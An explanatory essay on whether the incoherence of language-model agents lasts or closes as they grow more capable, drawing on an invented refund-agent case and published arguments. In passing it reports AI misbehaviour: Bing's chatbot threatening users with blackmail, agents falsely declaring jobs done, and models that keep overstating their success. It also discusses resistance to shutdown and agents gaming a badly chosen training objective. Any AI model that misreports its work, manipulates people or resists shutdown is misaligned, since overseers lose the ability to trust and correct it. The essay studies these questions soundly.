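# Whether the incoherence of language-model agents will last or close as they become more capable

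## What language-model agents are and what their incoherence means

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it finishes its task or the program stops it. Companies use these agents to write software, search the web and deal with customers. The agents are often inconsistent. They can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, respond differently to two phrasings of the same request, and lose track of long tasks.

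Researchers disagree about what this incoherence means. On the *lasting-incoherence view*, greater capability will not by itself make language-model agents coherent. If so, there is reason to doubt that they will ever pursue goals of their own with much persistence. On the *closing-gap view*, the incoherence is a kind of unreliability that larger models, better training and better engineering are removing. Much of the disagreement arises because writers use "incoherence" to mean different failings.

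### From predicting text to taking actions

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text split into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Developers set the weights in *pre-training*. During this stage, models process billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts.

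To generate a sentence, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This is called *sampling*, and a setting called the temperature controls how random it is. If the model's raw score for token i is z_i, the probability of drawing that token at temperature T is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. As T approaches zero, the program takes the top-scoring token every time. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and the model gives 70 per cent to "Certainly" and 30 per cent to "Unfortunately" as the first token of its reply. At temperature 1, about three in ten replies will open with "Unfortunately" and are likely to become refusals, because everything the model generates afterwards builds on that opening. Temperature zero removes most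 of this variation but not all, because rounding in the computer's arithmetic can differ slightly from run to run.

The *context window* is the amount of text that the model can take in at one time. The weights normally stay fixed while an agent works, so the window has to hold everything specific to the task, including the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which models recall the window's contents less accurately as the number of tokens in it grows.

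Anthropic defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents using databases of invented shoppers and orders. In one case, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a steel water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Store policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, not both. If she has to pick, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both sums. The agent handles the case correctly only if it tells her that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and then books the return.

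The software begins by putting the store's policy, a list of tools and Davis's first message into the context window. The model generates a line of text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as a search for her account by name and postcode. The software runs the search and adds the result to the window. The model then generates a call to fetch the order, and the cycle repeats through the price comparison, a message asking Davis to confirm, and the call that books the return. The model only produces text, and the software turns some of that text into actions on the database. Yao and colleagues cut each case off after thirty actions.

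Unlike in ordinary automation, no programmer has fixed the order of the steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process, and "workflow" for those that follow a path set in code. The model can check its progress using the results it gets from its environment at each step. But Anthropic warns that the model's freedom to choose its steps also brings "the potential for compounding errors".

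Engineers call the software around the model the *scaffold*, or *harness*. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers on agents and long tasks, says it includes the control loop, the protected space where tools run, the memory, the logic for retries and any coordination between several agents. The survey reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. An agent's coherence therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and a result for a model in one scaffold may not hold for the same model in another.

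Pre-training teaches a model to continue text as the people who wrote it would have. During 2024, according to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), developers gave a growing share of their computing power to later stages of training, many of which use *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores each attempt (by running tests on a piece of code, for instance), and training adjusts the weights to make the steps of successful attempts more probable. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the version with automatic checks the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison 2025). Models trained this way typically work through a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. When the attempts include tool calls, the same procedure trains models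 to act, including in situations that follow from their own mistakes. Such situations are rare in text written by competent people.

### Five ways for one refund to go wrong

Suppose an engineer runs Davis's case ten times and changes nothing. Seven runs end with the return of the bottle, two with the exchange, and one with an apology and no action. This agent lacks *cross-run consistency*, because repeated runs on the same task do not end the same way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averages this over all tasks to get the agent's score. Seven successes in ten give 0.16, five give 0, and ten give 1. The formula uses only success and failure, so the wrongly booked exchange and the apology count as the same outcome.

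Or Davis, who had earlier asked to "return" the bottle, asks to "send the bottle back for my money", and the agent directs her to the manufacturer. *Prompt robustness* is how consistently an agent behaves when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". They measure robustness as the success rate on reworded tasks divided by the success rate on the originals, capped at 1. This measure is rough, because an agent that solved one half of the tasks in the old wording and only the other half in the new would score a perfect 1.

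These two failings are hard to distinguish in practice. Yao and colleagues had a second language model play the customer at temperature 1, so the wording of the request changed on every run, while the agent itself ran at temperature 0. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best-performing model they tested, solved about 61 per cent of the retail cases on a single attempt but fewer than 25 per cent on all eight attempts. Much of the variation behind that drop must have come from the customer's phrasing.

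Long cases bring a different problem. Davis mentions that her address is wrong on all her orders, but the agent corrects only one, reports success and closes the case. Yao and colleagues saw GPT-4o do almost exactly this. *Long-run coherence* means that the actions within one run keep serving one goal and one evolving plan. Chen and colleagues contrast it with silent drift, forgotten commitments and self-contradiction. Because the plan can evolve, an agent that drops its plan on learning that the bottle has not yet arrived is doing what it should.

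Not every failed refund is a lapse of coherence, because an agent can pursue the right goal from start to finish and still get a sum wrong. Yao and colleagues sorted 36 GPT-4o failures by hand. In 19 per cent, the agent only partly resolved a request with several parts. More than half involved wrong details or wrong information, such as picking the wrong lamp out of a large inventory.

Suppose the customer lets the agent choose the form of compensation. When offered two options at a time, the agent picks a card refund over store credit, store credit over a replacement, and a replacement over a card refund. No ranking yields all three choices, because ranking the refund above the credit and the credit above the replacement means ranking the refund above the replacement. The agent lacks *preference consistency*, the property that a model's choices fit one stable ranking of outcomes.

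The last failing is visible only across many cases. In a week's work the agent pays one customer more than policy allows, denies the next a refund she is owed, and spends twenty steps tidying address records that nobody asked it to touch. Pleasing customers would explain the overpayment, and saving the store money would explain the denial, but no single aim explains all three actions. *Unity of purpose* is the degree to which a single goal accounts for everything a system does. Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, made this sense of coherence central to his 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He asked colleagues to rank animals, people, institutions and AI models by, among other things, how well their behaviour could be explained as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", where a utility function assigns a numerical score to each outcome. The colleagues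 agreed fairly well on which entities were intelligent but differed widely on which were coherent. Coherence is hard to judge partly because a sufficiently contrived goal can fit any record of behaviour. Asking whether a system has a single goal is therefore informative only if the goal is simple enough to state in advance and predicts what the system will do next.

### Why one kind of coherence does not bring the others

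A program that answers every message with "Refunds are not possible" has a success rate of zero on Davis's case, so the formula (2p − 1)² gives it a perfect consistency of 1. It responds to every rewording in the same way and never contradicts itself, but it is useless. A later study, *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variation between samples. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that, by this measure, a rock or a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as extremely coherent.

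An agent can also be inconsistent across runs but consistent within each one. Suppose its first action depends on random sampling. In half its runs it tries to save the sale, in the other half it tries to pay the customer off, and in every run it pursues the same aim through all thirty actions. Each customer would see a system with a single aim, even though that aim varies between runs. *The Hot Mess of AI* measured "cross-sample error-consistency", according to one of its authors, who conceded a version of this point in a reply to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The reply said the study had not examined the separate question of whether a model's errors agree with one another within a single transcript.

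Preference cycles can also be perfectly repeatable. An agent may prefer refund to credit, credit to replacement and replacement to refund on every run and in every wording. Long-run coherence does not require a single purpose. An agent might complete each assignment, a refund today and a database repair tomorrow, without an aim common to them all, much as a good contractor does. A commenter in the same discussion proposed separate names for two things that writers on AI risk tend to conflate. "Absolute coherence" would be the ability to combine many actions toward some task. "Relative coherence" would be how well a system's parts work together compared with what small rearrangements of them could achieve. A person who learns the theorems in a textbook without connecting them to anything else she knows becomes more capable but slightly less coherent in the relative sense.

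### The agents of 2023

The charge that agents are shallow and inconsistent began with the first popular ones. In the spring of 2023, weeks after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, programmers published two free scaffolds, AutoGPT and BabyAGI. Fortune (2023) described BabyAGI as software that turned GPT-4, which normally just outputs words, into an assistant that could take actions across the internet. The scaffold first prompted GPT-4 to write a to-do list for a goal, such as a seven-day meal plan, and then prompted it to work through the list one item at a time.

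GPT-4 could usually write a sensible list of tasks but had trouble following it. Understanding AI recounts an early review in which BabyAGI kept changing its first task and never moved on to the second. Chatterjee, in *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, reported that AutoGPT often got stuck in loops. By the end of 2023, most users had given up on both.

The newsletter Understanding AI traces this incoherence to a problem that the computer scientist Stephane Ross encountered around 2009, when he trained a neural network to steer a car in a video game by imitating his own play. Ross rarely left the middle of the road, so his recordings held few examples of how to get back to it. Once the network drifted a little, it faced a situation it had rarely seen in training, made another error, and soon went off the track. Models trained mainly to imitate human text could compound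 their errors in the same way. This explanation is plausible for AutoGPT and BabyAGI, but the newsletter presents it as likely, not as something anyone tested on them.

In the same year, Sohl-Dickstein made the broader charge that when language models behave unexpectedly, the cause is almost never a clearly defined goal. He wrote that the behaviour is badly thought out and changes with small things such as the wording of the prompt, the sampling method or the random seed (the number that fixes the random draws). This is evidence about prompt robustness and cross-run consistency, but his conclusion is about unity of purpose. A model can lack the first two and still have the third, so his conclusion needs a further argument.

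The agents he was describing are now outdated. According to Understanding AI, coding and research tools began to complete many-step assignments with some regularity in the second half of 2024. But Chen and colleagues, surveying the field in July 2026, still list agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift from their original goal.

This record partly supports both views, which disagree on two questions. The first is how each of the five kinds of coherence changes as models become more capable. Cross-run consistency might improve while unity of purpose stays the same, in which case each view would be partly right. The second is whether danger depends on coherence, and if so, on which kind. Sohl-Dickstein expected systems without a consistent goal to cause harm on the scale of industrial accidents and misinformation, and he expected the risk to human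 existence to come from systems that narrowly pursue a wrong goal. His critic answers that a superintelligence able to dominate humanity could still count as less coherent than a human being on the measure in *The Hot Mess of AI*. If the critic is right, we could learn little about how much harm a single run could do from finding that capable models vary a great deal from run to run.

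## The case that the incoherence will last

People who expect the incoherence to last make claims of different strength. Sohl-Dickstein argued in a 2023 essay that incoherence grows with intelligence. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a later study he co-wrote, claims only that making models larger will not remove it. Other writers hold that a language model has no lasting agent behind its text, so there is nothing that could be coherent. Evidence that incoherence does not grow with intelligence would not necessarily refute the other two claims.

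### The argument from constraint

Sohl-Dickstein challenged an assumption in the story of the paperclip maximizer, an AI that a factory owner asks to make paperclips and that overthrows governments to make more. The story requires an AI that is both very intelligent and "supercoherent", his word for behaviour far more coherent than that of any person or institution. He doubted that the two go together. Humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet their goals conflict and change, and they constantly sabotage themselves. His alternative, the hot mess theory, is that "the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be." An informal survey of colleagues was consistent with the theory, and he also gave an argument for it that can be judged without the survey.

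The argument is that to act for only one goal, a system must avoid everything that does not serve that goal, which is "an extremely strong constraint on its behavior". A more intelligent system is more complex, so it could do more things. The constraint then has to rule out more, which makes it harder to satisfy.

As an invented example, suppose the refund agent from the previous section has ten possible actions at each of thirty steps, and five of the ten serve the customer's request. Of all possible thirty-step runs, (1/2)^30, or about one in a billion, serve the request at every step. If a more capable agent has twenty possible actions at each step and still only five serve the request, the share drops to (1/4)^30, or about one in a billion billion.

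The second half of that calculation assumes greater capability adds useless options faster than useful ones. If ten of the twenty actions served the request, the share would not change. An agent that learns to write code gains many new ways to wreck the store's database, but it also gains new ways to finish the refund. The essay gives no reason to think the useless options always grow faster.

Sohl-Dickstein thinks that training a model toward a well-defined objective does not settle whether it will be coherent, because people use the trained model in situations where that objective no longer applies. Predicting the next word of a web page, for example, has little to do with handling refunds. Reinforcement learning aims at outcomes, but he says it usually lacks a fixed objective, because the algorithms often learn from out-of-date attempts and train several interacting models at once, such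 as one that chooses actions and another that judges them.

### Optimizers as a vanishing fraction of all systems

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Their experiments on model size gave mixed results, and they concluded that "scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate error-incoherence", the share of error due to variation between samples. They did not investigate the mechanism, but they gave reasons to expect this result, mainly a mathematical version of the argument from constraint.

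A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule. A language-model agent is a dynamical system whose state is roughly the text in its context window, which changes with every new token or tool result. An optimizer of a fixed loss is a special case, in which the changes serve to reduce a single unchanging score, the loss. Hägele and colleagues write that such optimizers have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. This means that a system picked at random has no chance of being one, just as a dart thrown at random at a wall has no chance of hitting a given line. As models grow and gain abilities, the space of states and actions expands, which on their account makes it harder to get a model to act as such an optimizer.

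In a blog post on the study, Hägele and colleagues add that the number of constraints needed for steady progress toward a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the state space. For example, if ten yes-or-no facts describe a customer's case, the case can be in 1,024 states, and with twenty facts it can be in more than a million. A perfectly goal-directed agent has to make a suitable move in every one of them.

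*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls the measure-zero claim vacuous. Its author, RobertM, did not think the claim merited a rebuttal of his own, so he published one written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The rebuttal is good. Nearly every interesting property has measure zero, including the ability to do arithmetic or produce grammatical English, so the same argument would imply that language models cannot write coherent text. They can, because training pushes systems toward useful behaviour rather than picking them at random. The share of all conceivable systems that behave usefully is therefore a poor guide to what training will produce.

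The argument from the exponential number of constraints fails for a similar reason. An agent does not need to learn a million separate moves if one short rule generates them all. The rule "find a fact that differs from what the customer asked for, and change it" gives a suitable move in each of the million states. Similarly, the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length, but this has not made larger models worse at grammar.

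Sohl-Dickstein replied that Claude's response was correct "and is the point". He wrote that developers almost always have to work hard to get any property they want in such a system. That is true, but the argument then no longer singles out coherence. Grammar and goal pursuit both have measure zero, and models learned grammar from pre-training years ago. Nobody can tell from the mathematics which of the two will be hard to get.

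The claim that survives is that developers have to train for coherence, since size alone does not make a model coherent. RobertM grants that this may be trivially true but answers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are already doing so, by putting great effort into systems that reliably solve very hard problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this effort goes into reducing the total amount of error, and that the companies are not putting meaningful pressure on the mix of consistent and random errors that remain.

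Both could be right, because an agent might fail only once in a thousand cases and still fail differently each time. A shop that uses the agent to handle refunds would care about how often it fails. Someone who wants to know whether the failures could add up to a plan would care about the mix of consistent and varying failures, and pressure to reduce the total does not obviously determine that mix. Hägele and colleagues' other reason is that variation accumulates over a run unless something corrects it. A similar reply applies, because developers can train agents to correct it and build systems that do.

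### A player of characters

The argument that no lasting agent lies behind the text starts from what pre-training produces. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, point out that the training text is full of characters, from novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews. A chatbot's hidden opening instructions describe a helpful assistant, and the most plausible continuation is whatever such an assistant would say. They call the model together with its sampling procedure a *simulator*, and the characters it produces *simulacra*. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but they say the simulator has none, and no agency of its own, "not even in a degraded sense".

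Shanahan and colleagues' best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks some yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. If the person regenerates that last message, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. It never chose an object at the start, and each reply only narrowed the set of objects that fit. They think the chatbot's character works in the same way. The model generates text from a range of roles that fit the conversation, without committing to one, and the range shifts as the conversation goes on.

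Shanahan and colleagues took the idea of simulacra from the 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus. In it, janus asks for a word for "something that roleplays minus the implication that someone is behind the mask" (quoted in a comment on *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*). On this account, the model has no goal of its own to find, and a larger model just plays more characters and plays them better. We should also expect models to be sensitive to wording, since a change of wording can suggest a different character. Shanahan and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 threatened some users with blackmail and told others it loved them.

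The account fits today's models less well, though, for reasons its proponents anticipated. Shanahan and colleagues say they focus on the model before reinforcement learning, whereas developers now put much more training on top. The commenter who quotes *Simulators* also raises the case of a model fine-tuned, meaning trained further, to always respond as one consistent character. If training makes that character overwhelmingly likely in almost every context, it matters much less that others were once possible. Shanahan and colleagues also admit that the weakness in twenty questions is "easily overcome", because the chatbot could write its object in a hidden note. Agents routinely keep such notes, and once a plan is in the context window, everything the model generates afterwards builds on it.

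They concede that when a model can send email or use other tools, the difference between playing a character that acts for itself and really acting for itself begins to look "a little moot". Science fiction often features a rogue AI that attacks people to protect itself, and a model with the right prompt will play that character. So their account gives a reason to doubt that a model has a single purpose across all its conversations, but much less reason to doubt that one character could pursue one goal through one long run.

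### Useful systems that stop short of maximizing

Unlike these arguments, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) considers what buyers want ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). A strict utility maximizer always takes the action that scores best on one fixed utility function, given its beliefs, so it has a reason to control anything that gives it influence over the outcome. No physical system can be such a maximizer, because the computation is intractable. Every real goal-seeker is what Grace calls a *pseudo-agent*, something that tends to bring about some outcome without taking every effective opportunity to do so.

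Grace imagines a spectrum of systems that act more and more like utility maximizers. It starts with a thermostat, followed by a thermostat that also works the windows. Far along it is a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Grace writes that humans might not be very far along the spectrum, but they already seem enough like utility maximizers to be alarming. She thinks it plausible that many useful systems could act even less like maximizers than humans do, and she calls these *weak pseudo-agents*. Her example is a machine that reliably tidies a house using a vast number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". Nothing in the machine would push it to become more single-minded.

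Buyers want goal-directedness because it saves them from working out the steps themselves. But if strict maximizers do drastic things whenever their goal is slightly wrong, a buyer who cannot state a goal perfectly has a reason to choose a less goal-directed system. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules predictably to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

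Pressure toward coherence might also come from inside the system. Writers on AI risk make what they call *coherence arguments*, which say that an agent with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards than it could, and so has a reason to repair them. Grace accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it always leads to consistency. For example, an entity might prefer apples to bananas, rate bananas and oranges equally, prefer both to pears, and prefer pears to apples. It notices that its treatment of oranges and pears is unstable, and lowers oranges to the level of pears. Now it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to oranges and pears, and pears to apples, which is still circular. She guesses that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones. More broadly, she argues that each of these pressures has a finite strength, so we have to measure how far and how fast it moves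 a given system.

Of the arguments that the incoherence will last, Grace's is the most likely to hold up as models improve, because it does not depend on models being bad at anything. A weak pseudo-agent could give the same result on every run, however the prompt is worded, and still lack unity of purpose, so making models fully reliable would not weaken her argument.

The argument's weak point is its example of the house-tidying machine. Grace says we shouldn't expect the machine to find new ways to reach its outcome, or to pursue that outcome reliably in unfamiliar circumstances, but coping with unfamiliar circumstances is much of what companies buy agents for. Commercial pressure therefore favours systems that do more than act on reflex, though nobody knows how much more. One of her sketches of the future, in which demand stays mostly with systems that transform inputs without trying to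 bring anything about, already looks dated. Another could still come true. In it, AI systems make strategic plans to keep Walmart profitable, but the plans never include manipulating everybody's brains, because the designers didn't build the systems to behave that way.

*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that existing work answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the risk argument avoids them. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* more usefully traces the disagreement to how superintelligent systems come about. A system that rapidly rewrites itself would probably continue until it looked coherent to itself, and so become a maximizer. In an economy where many pseudo-agents build the next ones, trust and reliability would shape the result more, and they may favour less agency.

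### Accidents instead of plans

If the incoherence lasts, failures should look like accidents. In Hägele and colleagues' example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Such accidents would do real damage, but they would not serve a common aim. Sohl-Dickstein adds that there would be plenty of warning, because an incoherent AI would be visibly unreliable at every stage of its development, whereas a supercoherent AI with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until that goal conflicted with human interests.

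He also described how his reassurance could fail. He suggested that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. On an arbitrary scale, a system with capability 10 and a coherent fraction of 0.8 scores 8, and one with capability 100 and a coherent fraction of 0.3 scores 30. The second system is less coherent but nearly four times as effective.

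Hägele and colleagues also state an exception to the prediction of accidents. They split a model's bias, its consistent error, into the average gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Suppose a store trains its agent on the number of cases closed. A better agent will consistently close more cases, including those of customers who never got their money. When the training objective is this poor, Hägele and colleagues worry that the second gap will dominate, because they expect both the random error and the first gap to shrink toward zero as models become more capable. The remaining failures would then be consistent, because the model would be pursuing a goal that the developers had rewarded by mistake.

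## The case that it is a capability gap that training closes

Supporters of the closing-gap view hold that agents cannot get much better at long tasks and stay as incoherent as they are now. They mostly argue from what long tasks require and from what buyers and training reward. An older argument from decision theory (the study of rational choice) has a stronger conclusion, that very capable agents will end up acting as if they had one fixed scale of value. The newer arguments are better, but they support a narrower conclusion.

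### What long tasks require

When the refund agent books Mei Davis's return, it has to act on a wish she stated earlier in the conversation and on two sums it worked out several steps before. In a thousand-step task, an agent has to do the same kind of thing hundreds of times. An agent that loses its plan will rarely finish such a task, so agents that finish longer tasks must have become more coherent over long runs.

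A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* considers a possible counterexample to this argument, a system that improves at everything except splitting new problems into ones it already knows how to solve. Such a system could beat most people at most tasks. But it would fail at a new problem even if it knew every fact and method the solution needed, because it would have to build a chain of steps that all serve one end. The commenter accepts that capability can increase without coherence in this way but calls the point moot, because the AI industry wants the kind of capability that includes long-run coherence.

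I find no good answer to this as far as long-run coherence goes.

The argument is less informative about where the coherence comes from. A scaffold can store the plan in a file and put it back into the context window at every step. Another commenter in the same discussion does not mind whether coherence comes from larger models, later training, the harness or a completely different design. The source also does not matter to someone who only wants to know whether AI systems will be coherent. But the lasting-incoherence view is that greater capability will not bring coherence *by itself*, and an agent that depends on its scaffold to remember the plan is compatible with that view.

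Companies also have a reason to build agents that stay coherent over long tasks. If a store tries out two refund agents, and the one that knows more about the products loses track of the task in one case out of five, the store will probably keep the other. Reinforcement learning selects for coherence earlier, during training. An attempt that corrects one of Davis's addresses and forgets the rest fails the check on the database, so training favours the attempts that correct them all. Some readers of Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay concluded from this kind of selection that an AI too incoherent to take over the world would also struggle to compete with more coherent systems in the market, and perhaps in training.

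But this selection removes only failures that someone notices and is harmed by. If the agent offers one customer store credit and the next a replacement, and both are satisfied, the store has no reason to change the agent.

The history of agents also offers some support. By late 2024, as developers put more computing power into training by trial and error, agents were finishing many-step assignments with some regularity, although the failures of AutoGPT and BabyAGI in 2023 could easily have seemed like a permanent flaw of language models. This is only one precedent, though, and examples of flaws that training has removed don't show how many remain.

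### The money pump

The older argument is that inconsistency harms any agent, whatever it wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, holds that inconsistent choices lead to "qualitatively destructive or dominated behaviors" (quoted in Ngo 2019, *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*). A dominated choice leaves the agent worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. Yudkowsky expects strong enough optimization to remove any inconsistency that humans could predict in advance.

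Suppose the agent that prefers a card refund (A) to store credit (B), store credit to a replacement (C), and a replacement to a card refund will pay 1 dollar for any swap it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent prefers each new item to the one it holds, so it pays three times. It now has A again and is 3 dollars poorer. If it started with 100 dollars and never learned, 33 rounds would leave it with 1 dollar. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. An agent whose choices fit a single ranking avoids this money pump because it stops paying once it holds the item it ranks highest.

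To get from here to a utility function, writers on AI risk usually cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of p_i × U(o_i), where p_i is the probability of outcome o_i and U(o_i) is its utility. The theorem says that an agent's preferences between lotteries can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

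- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

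The refund agent's cycle violates transitivity. If a trader could exploit every violation of the axioms, and advanced agents did not let themselves be exploited, then advanced agents would behave like expected utility maximizers.

### Why the theorem predicts so little

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this conclusion would tell us almost nothing even if it were true. His argument, as given in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, is that any behaviour maximizes some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The first premise holds even for a creature twitching on the ground, because we can assign utility 1 to the exact history in which it does what it in fact does and 0 to every other history.

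The trick works because the theorem does not define what an outcome is. Ngo considers a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller has wasted $150 if outcomes are places, but may simply enjoy a round trip if outcomes are whole histories. People do have preferences about histories, so we can't dismiss them as a technicality. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read her book in every one of the next thousand years. The state of the world at the end of that period might not contain enough information to show whether she succeeded. Even an agent that cares only about the present state of the world never returns to quite the same state, since it is older and has new memories.

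The argument therefore yields predictions only with a further premise about what the agent cares about, which training might supply. If developers score the refund agent on the final state of the database and deduct points for each step, returning to an earlier state lowers its score. But this is the selection argument again, and the theorem adds little to it.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT) disputes an earlier step. He went through the theorems that writers cite and found none that proves an agent must maximize expected utility or risk dominated choices. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention exploitation. The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated choices, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pumps are separate arguments with their own assumptions, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness fails.

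Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. You might prefer neither, and still prefer neither after someone adds a dollar to the egg. If you had been indifferent, the dollar would have made you choose the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and completeness rules such gaps out. A trader could try to exploit the gap by offering you the album for the egg and the dollar, and then the egg alone for the album, which would leave you a dollar poorer. But your preferences don't require you to accept the second trade. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything that you like less than an option you have already turned down. Under this policy, you would keep the album, because you had already given up the egg and the dollar, which you prefer to the egg alone.

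Thornley shows that this policy blocks every money pump for completeness. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, the policy also never makes it act against a preference. The refund agent's preferences are cyclic, so the policy can make it do so. After giving up A for C, it would have to refuse B because it prefers A to B, even though it also prefers B to C. Thornley's objection therefore doesn't affect the simple money pump against cycles, but it defeats the further argument for a complete utility function.

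Researchers have tried to make use of gaps in agents' preferences. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) describes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Under some further assumptions, such an agent would pursue its task effectively but never accept a loss to make a longer run more likely, so it would not resist being shut down. If this works in advanced agents, developers could deliberately build competent agents with incomplete preferences.

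A money pump also does no harm unless a trader knows about the agent's cyclic preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. Fraudsters have easier methods, such as lying. A developer with a limited training budget might do better to teach the agent to spot false claims than to fix a cycle that no customer will trigger.

### A pressure of unknown strength

A weaker version of the argument survives Shah's objection. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies that coherence can make some behaviour more probable without ruling any out. She adds that behaviour alone doesn't show whether an agent is coherent. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one because they are happy there and the other because they cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Only the second couple has a conflict to resolve,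 so their car is more likely to drive off.

Grace also imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership, which adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than before, and can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant just wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it is wasting money by its own standards, though an observer could always say that it wanted exactly this series of purchases. The assistant might correct itself, its developers might correct it, or a less wasteful competitor might replace it.

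She expects such corrections to be modest. An agent that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting one peculiar sequence of trades. After the correction it wastes less, so it is better at pursuing what it already wanted. She therefore concludes that pressure toward coherence is probably also pressure toward goal-directed behaviour. But she does not know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. An agent without anything like preferences might not be subject to it at all, although its makers could still have reasons to change the agent.

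### Reliable agents without a single purpose

Supporters of the closing-gap view differ in how much they claim. RobertM expects both the random and the consistent parts of models' error to shrink as models become more powerful, but is not confident about which will shrink faster. One reply to his post calls the premise of *The Hot Mess of AI* "ridiculous", given how eager the industry is to do well on the tests of METR, which measures how long a task agents can complete. Another commenter says that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have to pursue long, complex goals coherently to get anything useful done. These claims are all about doing assigned work well, and none of them requires an agent to have one goal behind all its work.

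Higher reliability brings some coherence automatically. By Rabanser and colleagues' formula, an agent that succeeds at a task 95 per cent of the time has a consistency of 0.81, and one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has a consistency of 0.96. But however high its success rate, an agent may still lack a unified purpose. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* gives the example of someone who values dogs and diamonds. This person can learn to make sensible plans that don't throw away chances of getting more of either, without acquiring one utility function that applies in every context. The essay draws on *shard theory*, which holds that values are influences on decisions, that particular situations activate them, and that reinforcement strengthens or weakens them. If shard theory is right, training could make each of these influences more effective without merging them.

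Some persistent behaviour in current models fits this picture. *models may behave differently in graded episodes* describes models that keep presenting their work as more successful than it is. A model that did this to please its users should stop when a user makes clear that he hates it, but the behaviour continues. The essay calls it "reflex-like" because the model repeats the behaviour without adapting it to reach a longer-term result. This is an observer's impression, not an experiment, but it shows why persistence alone is poor evidence of a goal.

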